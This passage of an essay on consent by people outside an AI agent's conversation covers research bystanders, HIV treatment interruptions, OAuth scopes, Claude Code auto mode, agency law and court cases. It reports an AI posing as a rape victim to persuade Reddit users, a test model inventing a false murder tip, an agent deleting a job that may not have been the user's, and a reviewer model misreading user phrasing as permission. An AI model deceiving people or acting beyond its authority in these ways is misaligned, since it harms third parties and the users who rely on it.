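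In 2020, and again at the workshop, she compared this limit with the one in negligence law. People may legally expose strangers to more than minimal risk, without consent or compensation, as long as they behave reasonably. Whether their behavior is reasonable depends on how valuable the activity is, whether there is a safer way to do it, and whether the people in danger could avoid the harm. She thought the choice between the two limits depends on whether research risks are special, as the present system assumes.

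From the bystander's point of view, it is hard to see why risks from research should be judged differently from other risks. Someone who catches Zika from a volunteer is just as ill as someone who catches it from a returning tourist. The researchers did infect the volunteer on purpose, but anyone applying a test of reasonableness can take that into account by asking whether the researchers had a safer way to learn the same thing. The test's main weakness is that it is vague. Courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong, whereas researchers and agents would have to apply it to their own plans.

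Frowe (2020), in *Bystanders, risks, and consent*, argues that the limit on risk to bystanders should rise with the trial's expected benefit. Suppose two trials each expose the neighbours to a one in 100,000 chance of serious illness. One could bring forward a vaccine during an epidemic, and the other could make a hay fever tablet work slightly faster. A fixed limit would permit both trials or neither. On Frowe's view, the same risk could be acceptable for the vaccine but not for the tablet.

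This seems right, but it makes the limit depend on a forecast by people who want the trial to go ahead. The benefits of the Zika trial looked much smaller once the panel asked whether anyone would wait for the results. An agent's principal may be just as optimistic about their own project, so the agent should not rely on the principal's estimate of the benefits to justify putting other people in more danger.

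### Using people and harming them as a side effect

Researchers may sometimes impose risks on bystanders without asking them, but they must ask participants before exposing them to the same risks. Walen (2020) argues in *Using, risking, and consent* that this is because researchers use participants as a means. For example, they infect volunteers to learn from what happens in the volunteers' bodies. Bystanders may face a similar danger, but researchers don't use them to get results.

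One way to tell whether a study uses people or harms them only as a side effect is to imagine that they aren't there. A challenge trial can't produce results without volunteers, but it would work just as well without neighbours, so any harm to the neighbours is a side effect. Frowe argues that harming people as a side effect is easier to justify than harmfully using them, which is very hard to justify without their consent.

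Philosophers often illustrate this with a runaway tram. Many people think a driver may steer it away from five people, even though it will kill one person on the other track. Far fewer think someone may push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the tram. Both actions kill one person, but only the second uses that person's body to save the others.

A real study can use some people and endanger others. In another example from the OHRP workshop, a professor wrote to 200 top restaurants claiming that a diner had got severe food poisoning, to see how the managers would respond. The professor used the managers, because the study depended on their replies. The cooks were bystanders whose jobs were at risk. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's test needed a webpage for the model to practise on but didn't need anyone to read the false tip, so any harm to the police was a side effect.

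If Walen and Frowe are right, a participant's refusal carries more weight than a bystander's. Participants who refuse are withholding their own bodies from a study that needs them, while bystanders who refuse are trying to stop something other people have agreed to do together. Steel's argument about the driver and the downstairs neighbour is a separate reason to doubt that bystanders always have the power to stop a study.

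The main objection is that equal risks deserve equal protection. Shah told the workshop that there is no good moral distinction between bystanders and participants who have not consented. An infection does the same damage to either, and participants can at least hope to benefit from the experimental treatment.

Walen and Frowe can accept that the two injuries matter equally. In their view, using someone without consent is a wrong in addition to the injury. This undermines Fernandez Lynch's comparison, because a study still uses participants who never consented. Minimal risk might be the right limit for those participants but too strict for bystanders.

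Some studies blur the distinction. To find out whether a drug prevents HIV, researchers need participants who have sex with people who may carry the virus. The trial depends on these partners, so they are not bystanders in the ordinary sense, but it can succeed without harming them. Trials of possible HIV cures don't depend on the participants' partners at all, but may lead to their infection.

Researchers use participants, while any harm to bystanders is a side effect. That difference is a good reason to ask participants first, even when the danger is small, but a much weaker reason to leave bystanders unprotected. People who can't veto a risk may still have a claim to a warning, a vaccine or a safer design, any of which could be worth more to them than a vote on whether the study goes ahead.

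### Trials that interrupt HIV treatment

Daily pills can suppress HIV so well that people who take them live a normal lifespan and do not pass the virus to their sexual partners. To test a possible cure, researchers often ask participants to stop taking the pills and then check whether the virus returns. If it does, the participants can become infectious again.

*Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* (Eyal and Deeks, 2019) explains that the danger to participants' partners depends on the purpose of the trial. If researchers want to know whether they have eliminated the virus, they can test participants at least weekly and restart the pills as soon as they detect it. If they want to know whether the immune system can control the virus, they may have to let it multiply for several weeks first. In a study of monkeys, a related virus rebounded within two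 to three weeks and stayed at high levels for several more before the animals controlled it. Restarting the pills early in a human trial would protect partners but could keep researchers from finding out that a participant's immune system can do the same.

Deeks thinks these interruptions are sometimes unavoidable, but David Margolis, another HIV researcher, doubts that many of the studies need them. Even a small risk to partners is unreasonable if researchers could learn the same thing without it.

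*Antiretroviral Therapy Interruption (ATI) in HIV-1 Infected Patients* reports that at least two participants have infected a partner during a treatment interruption, one in a vaccine trial called LIGHT and the other in a trial in Barcelona. Donn Colby, a doctor who studies HIV, told the OHRP workshop about two infections, apparently the same ones. In both cases the researchers knew about the regular partner and had already counselled them, so counselling alone does not always prevent infection.

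Asking a partner for consent would reveal that the participant has HIV, which the partner may not know. South Africa's national medical association advises health workers not to tell partners without the patient's consent, according to the *Protocol* for a study of couples' HIV testing. Researchers can respect both the partner's claim over their own body and the participant's claim over private information by not enrolling that participant.

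This is what Eyal (2019), in *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies*, usually recommends when a regular partner would remain uninformed. Eyal admits that nobody has settled how much protection researchers owe to bystanders. In the meantime, he would adopt any measure that protects them substantially, costs little and wrongs nobody else. He calls these measures low-hanging fruit, and they include the following:

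- Researchers exclude people who report unsafe sex, or whose regular partner opposes condoms and preventive drugs.
- They counsel participants about safe sex throughout the trial.
- They offer preventive drugs, known as PrEP, to regular partners who know about the trial.
- They give these partners the right to refuse before the trial begins.
- They plan in advance how to test and treat a partner who may have caught the virus.

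The right to refuse is the most demanding of these measures. Eyal thinks it is practical because early trials need few participants. He adds that exclusion would not deprive anyone of vital treatment, since many of these trials are risky for participants too. A refusal also removes only one participant, so it doesn't create the problem of sixty people each being able to veto the same action.

Walen and Frowe's argument doesn't require this veto, because the trial doesn't use the partners. But the danger is serious, it falls on people the researchers can identify, and asking takes little effort once partners know about the trial. Those are good reasons to ask, and to accept a refusal, even if it is unclear whether partners have a right to refuse. An agent could follow the same policy in similar cases.

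Casual partners are harder to protect. Researchers usually can't contact them individually, so they have to rely on choosing participants carefully and encouraging them to take precautions. Researchers can also easily overlook partners when designing a trial. Participants who receive a placebo avoid the side effects of the experimental drug, but their partners don't benefit from that and face a slightly higher risk of infection because a placebo cannot control the virus.

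Few studies have asked partners what they think. Dong, Ngcobo and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of an analytical treatment interruption on partners and family members*, interviewed ten people close to women in a trial in Durban, South Africa. Five were male partners, two with HIV and three without. The others were two mothers, two sisters and a cousin.

All three partners without HIV knew they could catch it and accepted the risk. One said he had played an important part by accepting the trial, because another man might not have agreed. Another had stopped taking PrEP every day after reading online that he could take it around the times he had sex. He worried that it might not work, and he thought this was partly why he and his partner fought. A man who had HIV himself had feared that his partner's family would blame him for letting her stop treatment.

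The interviews probably missed the people with the most reason to object. Only 9 of the 20 women in the trial referred anyone, and some had not told the people close to them about their HIV or the trial. Dong and colleagues suspect that the partners they reached were more accepting than most. *It comes altogether as one* reports interviews in which American couples with only one HIV-positive partner were uncomfortable with the idea of interrupting treatment.

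The Durban findings also show a drawback of Eyal's recommendation. If researchers excluded every woman whose regular partner didn't know about the trial, they might lose many of the women who find it hardest to disclose that they have HIV. Offering PrEP can be difficult too, since many research sites can't supply it to people outside the trial or accept the liability. Eyal, however, denies that protecting partners would make researchers legally responsible for infections.

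### Participants who have not consented

American researchers may sometimes study people without their consent. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* lists the four conditions in an older version of the federal rules:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk to participants.
- Waiving consent will not adversely affect their rights and welfare.
- Researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver.
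- Whenever appropriate, researchers will give participants more information afterwards.

The current rules add a fifth condition, under which researchers may use private information in identifiable form only if they could not practicably do the study otherwise. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) allows waivers on similar terms in minimal-risk trials of products such as drugs and medical devices.

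The practicability condition is easy to abuse. If researchers could treat likely refusals as a practical difficulty, they could skip consent where it matters most. They need a better reason, such as records so old that nobody can find the people in them.

Emergency research can involve much greater risk. A patient whose heart has stopped can't consent, and doctors may not have time to find a relative. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created a "narrow exception" for such cases. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit.

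Researchers must also consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. According to FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors*, they have to publish information about the trial before it starts and after it ends. They should consider what the community tells them, but as Steel notes, they don't have to follow it. Consultation therefore doesn't replace the patient's consent, although it may reveal problems the researchers missed.

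Fernandez Lynch considered emergency research a poor model for bystanders. One clear difference is that the experimental treatment may save the patient's life, whereas a bystander usually gets only the risk.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts to tailor the argument.

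The researchers had not asked the users for consent. The forum required people to disclose AI-written comments, and its moderators learned about the experiment only after it had ended. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators complained to the university, which issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. In April 2025, the moderators made the experiment public, and the team later decided not to publish the results.

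The users who received these replies were research subjects, not bystanders, because the researchers needed them to read the arguments and measured whether they changed their minds. People who only read the discussions were closer to bystanders, since the experiment would have worked without them, but they too may have believed an invented story about rape.

The researchers said that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the test would be realistic only if users were unaware of it. Disclosure probably would have affected the results. The American conditions for waiving consent did not bind a Swiss team, but they are a useful comparison. The need for secrecy would help to meet only the condition that the research could not practicably be done without a waiver. Even that is doubtful, because OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness using posts from the same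 forum, without posting the replies there. It is also hard to argue that the researchers respected users' rights and welfare, since they profiled users and deceived them about who they were talking to. Most users probably came to little harm, but a rape survivor might have confided in an AI posing as another survivor.

The researchers also misled the model that profiled the users. They told it that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. An agent often can't check such a claim, but it can notice when one is implausible. Strangers on a public forum are unlikely to have agreed to a secret experiment, so before acting, the agent should ask for evidence of consent that comes from the users themselves.

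## Whose approval do AI agents seek now?

Today's AI agents mostly seek approval from the people who give them instructions. Developers designed the agents' permission systems mainly to stop an agent from harming its own user, for example by leaking the user's files, and to let websites and other services control who uses them. These systems rarely account for other people.

### Access scopes and signed credentials

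An agent needs access before it can do much outside the conversation. If a user wants it to read a calendar, the calendar service typically shows the user a page listing the access the agent is requesting, and the user clicks to allow it. The service then gives the agent a digital token that permits only that access. Engineers call these limits scopes, and many services handle this process with a standard called OAuth 2.0.

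The service has now recorded that the user agreed to share the calendar. The user's colleagues and dentist never saw the page, so the service has no record of what they think about an agent reading their appointments.

A scope also can't express conditions, as Kadaboina points out in *Anumati* (2026). It determines whether an agent may use a function, but not, for example, whether the agent may keep the results or pass them on. Suppose the manager of the housing cooperative gives an agent access to the residents' address list. The same permission would let the agent write to the residents about the new camera or send the whole list to a face-recognition company.

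South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding a signed credential that would identify the agent, the user it acts for and what that user has allowed. A service could check the signature. In one of their examples, a user who wants a flight would authorise the agent to buy from particular booking sites, which would store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. The user would not have to paste a card number into the conversation and tell the agent to stick to a budget. The user could also issue separate credentials for work and home, so that a service would reject an attempt to fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

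The credential is still a proposal, though it extends standards that services already use. It would help outsiders by letting websites distinguish an agent with a real user behind it from an anonymous bot. If the Philadelphia police had required one on their form, they could have traced the false murder tip to Anthropic immediately, although a tip line has good reasons to accept anonymous messages. But the credential records only the user's agreement, so proof that the manager sent the agent wouldn't show that the neighbour had agreed to a hole in the wall.

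### Approval prompts

An agent with access may still have to ask before taking a particular step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says these requests prevented users from starting a large task and walking away.

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93 percent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97 percent. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no when they consider the job as a whole.

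Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

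Repetition therefore made people less careful, but most of them missed the danger even at the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. Both facts could have skewed the 13.6 percent figure, but the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be reassuring.

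Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

This matters to third parties because the prompt may be a human's last chance to consider an action before it affects them. If the user approves the action by reflex, nobody has thought about the neighbour, and even a user who reads the whole prompt can't consent on the neighbour's behalf.

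People outside the conversation would probably get just as tired of being asked. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that asking for explicit consent to every decision would repeat the failure of cookie banners, which taught people to click without reading. Kadaboina built a system that made a technology company's customers accept each new version of the company's terms, and the median customer spent less than four seconds on the page. An agent that needs a resident's consent should therefore send one clear request about the whole plan, as the 39 percent figure suggests.

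### Automatic approval

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. The reviewer blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. The reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment.

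Some of auto mode's rules protect people other than the user, or at least the user's colleagues. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode is meant to block this, along with changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create.

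However, the reviewer mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. If the user had named a colleague's job and told the agent to delete it, that instruction might have been enough. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also focuses on what the user asked for. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These figures would exclude harm to someone else that the user explicitly requested.

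Determining what the user has agreed to is already hard. In Anthropic's test on 52 risky actions from real sessions, the reviewer missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to a command that overwrites the code's history. An agent would make the same mistake if it took "replace the intercom" as permission for everything the replacement might involve.

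The reviewer also never sees the emails and web pages that the agent reads, because Anthropic removes them in case an attacker has hidden instructions there. But third parties usually answer by email, so if the neighbour writes back to refuse the drilling, the agent will see the refusal and the reviewer won't. It might be safer to let the reviewer see refusals but not permissions, since a forged "yes" could lead to a hole in someone's wall, while a forged "no" would usually cause only delay.

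### What the developers' documents say about outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses and developers that build on Claude, and the users. Claude should care about the wellbeing of everyone else, whom it calls non-principals, and be honest and considerate towards them, but it should not represent their interests. If it negotiates for a buyer, for instance, it may not lie to the seller, but it doesn't have to get the seller a good price.

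Claude should also treat any instructions in a non-principal's message as information to consider, which it doesn't have to obey. This is sensible, because otherwise anyone who could email an agent could control it. But a refusal is different from an instruction. The neighbour has no authority to tell the agent what to do for the cooperative, but can make the drilling wrong by saying no.

The constitution lists consent as one of eight considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm. Others include how likely and severe the harm is and how many people it affects. Its example of consent is a user who wants information that could harm only that user, so the person consenting is a principal.

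Weighing consent in this way could give the wrong answer about the wall. The hole is small, a builder can fill it, and it affects one household, while sixty residents would get a better front door. If the neighbour's refusal counted as just one more drawback, the benefits could easily outweigh it, but a right to refuse is supposed to prevent that kind of weighing.

The constitution is firmer elsewhere. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. It also tells Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within the user's "own life and purview", and a neighbour's wall is outside the manager's purview.

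The constitution holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does on its own judgement than for things a principal explicitly requests. In its example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments spontaneously is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. This distinction is useful because principals rarely specify the steps that affect outsiders. The manager asked for a camera by Monday and didn't mention the neighbour's wall, so if the agent mounts the camera there, it is acting on its own judgement. Likewise, Anthropic told its model to invent tasks for a web page, and the model invented a witness without being told to.

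OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) lists several ways to reduce the damage from a model's errors, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. To deal with harmful instructions, it says the model should follow users and developers unless their instructions fall into specific categories that require it to refuse or give a safer answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that when instructions are incomplete, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

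Limiting side effects would protect many third parties whom nobody thinks to ask, but an agent would still not know whose permission would make an effect acceptable. The rule also doesn't cover some important cases if "side effect" strictly means an effect that is not part of the means to the goal. Drilling into the wall and scanning each face at the door are both part of the means of installing the camera. OpenAI probably uses the term more loosely, but an agent that looked only for accidental damage could overlook both.

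### What the law of agency adds

Agency law has many more rules about people who deal with an agent. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal tells it to do. This includes implied authority to do whatever it can reasonably understand the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law*, by the computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai, gives the example of an agent who must send a document by overnight mail. If the principal names no courier, the agent may choose one. But if the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

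Apparent (or ostensible) authority can bind a principal even to orders it had privately forbidden. A job title and business cards may be enough to create it. An agent also implicitly guarantees that it has the authority it claims, so an outsider who loses money because the agent lacks that authority can sue the agent. If the agent conceals that it is acting for someone else, the outsider can hold the agent itself to the deal.

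These rules work on human agents because humans, unlike software, can lose money. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) therefore doesn't recommend applying agency law directly to software. It treats the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leaves the methods to engineers. For instance, a shop's payment system can decline an order that exceeds the buyer's credit limit, regardless of how the agent assesses its own authority.

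Disclosure is the most useful of these duties for consent. *AI Agents and the Law* argues that developers should train agents to reveal that they are AI agents and whom they represent. A neighbour who gets a message about drilling needs to know both to give an informed answer, and whom to complain to if the builder hits a pipe.

The duty of loyalty, by contrast, requires an agent to put its principal's interests first, so outsiders can't expect it to look after theirs. The agent still may not wrong them, because a principal's authority never overrides the law. Property law determines whether the neighbour may refuse the drilling, and agency law helps determine who has to pay if the agent has the hole drilled anyway.

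### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, shoppers allowed an AI agent to act for them, but Amazon refused to let the agent use its store. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can find and buy things through a user's own Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant's traffic a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law.

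On March 9, 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if its customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Under that view, an agent would need permission from both the customer and the store to shop.

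The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had ruled on agents under this law before. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers. The court therefore concluded that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

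The court treated the agent as part of the customer's browser, so it did not decide whether a customer's permission outweighs a shop's refusal. An agent that contacted Amazon directly from its developer's servers might get a different ruling. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and set no general principle for AI agents. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*.

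Amazon can reasonably claim a right to refuse, because it owns the computers. But it had already admitted these customers, and it is less clear that a shop may also choose the tools its customers use. Either way, Amazon was in a much better position than most third parties, because it knew about the agent in advance, said no before the agent arrived, and could afford to go to court.

### The Otter litigation

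Otter makes a meeting assistant that joins, records and transcribes video calls. The people suing the company say someone else's assistant recorded them on calls without their consent. eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports their complaint that the assistant never asks the other participants for permission. An Otter user can have an email sent to the other participants beforehand, but this feature is off by default. Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent* reports that the complaint also alleges that Otter trains its own models on the conversations, and that the assistant can join without explicit consent from anyone, even the host, if the host has linked Otter to a service such as Zoom.

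In an April 2026 reply, Otter argued that the plaintiffs had not shown any injury or plausibly alleged that they disclosed anything private (MLex, *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims*, 2026). In August, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims about unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. The judge let the claims about real-time interception, eavesdropping and the collection of voice data proceed (Mealey's, *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns*, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether Otter broke the law.

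Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* discusses a similar case against another transcription company. It says a central question in both cases is whether the service is a third-party eavesdropper or a tool of the user who consented to it. The Ninth Circuit had to answer nearly the same question about Comet, but classifying the service as a tool would resolve less of the dispute here. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant agrees, but California generally requires everyone's agreement to record a confidential conversation. A host who secretly records such a call in California has a legal problem whether the tool is an AI assistant or a tape recorder. If Otter does train its models on the recordings, it is using them for its own purposes as well as the host's.

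Better design could give the other participants more say. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* reports that some systems let only the host or subscriber control the assistant, while others let every participant pause or stop the transcription. A stop button for everyone is the closest that current products come to a right to refuse. But it works only for people who notice the assistant, and it doesn't erase what they have already said. An email beforehand would tell them in time, but someone who then joins because they could lose their job for missing the call has not freely agreed to the recording.

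### Proposals to give others a say

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes rules that would resolve much of Amazon's dispute in the customers' favour. People who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. In return, the agent should identify itself and the person it acts for, which Perplexity's assistant did not do. On sites that people may use anonymously, the agent would only have to show that someone had authorised it.

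Platforms could still restrict agents to prevent concrete harm. A restriction would have to serve that purpose, be the mildest one that works and do more good than harm. Platforms could restrict agents to prevent fraud, avoid overloading servers or protect the privacy of third parties, but not to protect themselves from competition. They could also reserve some spaces for humans, such as a support group. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a closely related bill, the AI AGENT Act, in June 2026.

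One objection is that a platform may forbid people to share an account with a friend, so it should also be able to forbid them to share it with an agent. The paper replies that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, whereas the agent gets nothing for itself. The company behind the agent may still benefit, but the paper argues that an agent that collects training data for its developer has exceeded what the user delegated.

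These rules would give third parties some protection, but they would depend on the platform for it. A messaging service could stop agents from copying group chats because the other members had not agreed, or it could let them, and the members would have no way to refuse. The service could also cite the members' privacy as a pretext for excluding a rival's agent.

Kadaboina's *Anumati* proposes rules for when one agent calls on another to do part of a job. The called agent would publish its terms in a form that software can read. The calling agent would have to record, for every clause, whether it understood the clause and whether it disputed it. Before each later action, it would record which clause applied and why the action was or wasn't allowed. The called agent could refuse any service governed by a disputed clause, and in a stricter version it would have to approve each action in advance.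 If the terms changed, or the calling agent switched to a different model, the two agents would have to go through the terms again.

Kadaboina built a demonstration in which a marketing agent asked a data-analysis agent to combine customers' session data. The terms prohibited combining the data to profile individual behaviour. The system denied the request when the marketing agent gave profiling as its purpose, but allowed it when the agent gave statistical analysis. An agent could state the acceptable purpose and then do something else, and Kadaboina concedes that the system relies on agents to report honestly. The records would at least make bad faith easier to prove afterwards.

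In *Anumati*, "consent" means that the calling agent accepts the called agent's terms. The customers in the demonstration do not consent to anything. The prohibition on profiling protects them, but only because the data-analysis agent's owner chose to include it.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026, raises the question of bystanders most directly but answers it only in part. It suggests procedures for group consent and negotiation when an agent acts for several people. It also describes fixed gates in an agent's code that block certain sensitive actions without approval, whatever the agent's reasoning. The cooperative could use such a gate to stop the agent from sending any resident's photograph to the camera company until that resident agrees. Doing the same for couriers would be much harder, because the agent has no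 list of the couriers whose agreement it would need.

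## Who may answer for people who cannot be asked?

An agent may be unable to ask someone for several reasons. Infants and unconscious patients lack the capacity to decide. Other people could decide, but the agent can't identify them or reach them in time. A large group can't give a single answer unless somebody speaks for it, and animals and people not yet born can't answer at all. Someone else might answer in each case, but the basis of their right to do so differs. A daughter who knows her mother's wishes can report them, but nobody can report the wishes of a person who doesn't exist yet.

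### Patients who can't decide

Doctors often treat people who can't answer. The Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) describes how treatment is usually decided in these cases. Doctors first look for a living will, where the patient wrote down their wishes in advance. If there isn't one, relatives or legal representatives work out what the patient would presumably want. In an emergency that leaves no time for this, doctors do what is best for the patient.

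This order combines two standards that *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* compares. Under substituted judgment, the proxy makes the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what most promotes the patient's overall well-being. The standards conflict when, for example, a Jehovah's Witness needs a blood transfusion to survive. Substituted judgment also requires that the patient once held views, so a baby's parents can only use best interests. Parents therefore have less freedom when deciding for their baby than for themselves. An adult may refuse a transfusion for religious reasons, but courts generally don't let parents refuse one that would save their child's life.

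*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided, with a moral claim that others should follow that decision. Relatives often get the factual question wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) discusses 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and separately asked their proxies to guess the answers. The proxies were right in about 68 percent of 19,526 pairs of answers. Proxies chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. The finding about discussions is less certain, because *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two studies from the 1990s in which they improved proxies' accuracy. The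 median agreement across the studies that paper reviews is 71 percent.

Even these figures may flatter the proxies, because people often agree by chance. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gave 200 pairs of patients and proxies four scenarios about strokes. In the easiest, a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 96 percent of the proxies predicted correctly. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, and so did 97.5 percent of the proxies on their behalf. If the proxies had known nothing about their own patients and had simply said yes that often, the expected agreement would have been

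0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95.

The proxies did much worse when asked about joining a trial whose design would adapt as results came in. Of the 100 patients whose proxies said they would want to take part, 43 said they would not. Wrongly predicting a yes is the more worrying mistake for an agent seeking consent, because the agent would then treat a refusal as permission.

When relatives answer for a patient, their answers partly reflect their own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own, and that some errors may come from different attitudes to risk. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* studied 218 patients and found that 75 percent of patients and 59 percent of family members gave priority to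 not being a burden. Families cared more than patients about prolonging life.

A crude rule can predict what treatment a patient would want as accurately as a relative can. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule which predicts that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the proxies 78.4 percent. If accuracy were all that mattered, hospitals could replace many relatives with such a rule.

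But a proxy also does things a rule can't, such as questioning the doctors or noticing that the patient seems frightened. Many patients may also care who decides for them. An agent should therefore look for the person with authority to answer, even if someone else could guess more accurately. It should ask that person "Would your mother have agreed to this?" rather than "Do you mind if we do this?", because the two questions can easily get different answers.

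### Groups that decide for their members

When a group has an elected body, the agent may need only that body's consent. As earlier sections described, legislatures set common rules, and indigenous communities can consent collectively without unanimity. Private associations can likewise decide matters that their members joined or elected them to settle.

In *Nahrstedt v. Lakeside Village Condominium Association* (1994), a woman wanted to keep three cats in a building that banned them. The California Supreme Court held that such a ban binds an owner if it was in the building's recorded rules when she bought her home, unless it is unreasonable for the building as a whole. An owner consents to the ban by buying a home under those rules. The legislature later returned part of the decision to individual owners by giving those in buildings with newer or amended rules the right to keep at least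 one pet.

A union's authority can go further. American unions bargain for everyone in a workplace unit, including workers who voted against them, and in return must represent all of them fairly. Illinois law requires a company to get permission from a worker or an authorised representative before collecting the worker's fingerprints. In *Miller v. Southwest Airlines* (2019), where workers clocked in with their fingerprints, a federal appeals court held that the unions could have agreed on the workers' behalf, and left a labour board to decide whether they had.

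This case is awkward for the view that people keep control over their own bodies and private information. The court had a reason, since timekeeping is a working condition and unions exist to negotiate working conditions. But an employer can easily let one worker use a card while another uses a fingerprint, so the workers didn't all need to use the same method. When members can choose separately without much trouble, it seems better to let them.

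A group should settle matters that need one answer for everybody. A building's front door has one lock, for example, so a board that the residents elect is the obvious body to choose it. The board can't agree to an operation for a resident, open her letters or release her from a promise to a friend. It also can't bind people who never joined, such as a neighbour. Before relying on a group's answer, an agent should find out whether the group's rules cover the matter and whether the deciding body actually voted, because an enthusiastic email from the chair doesn't count as a vote.

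### Presumed and hypothetical consent

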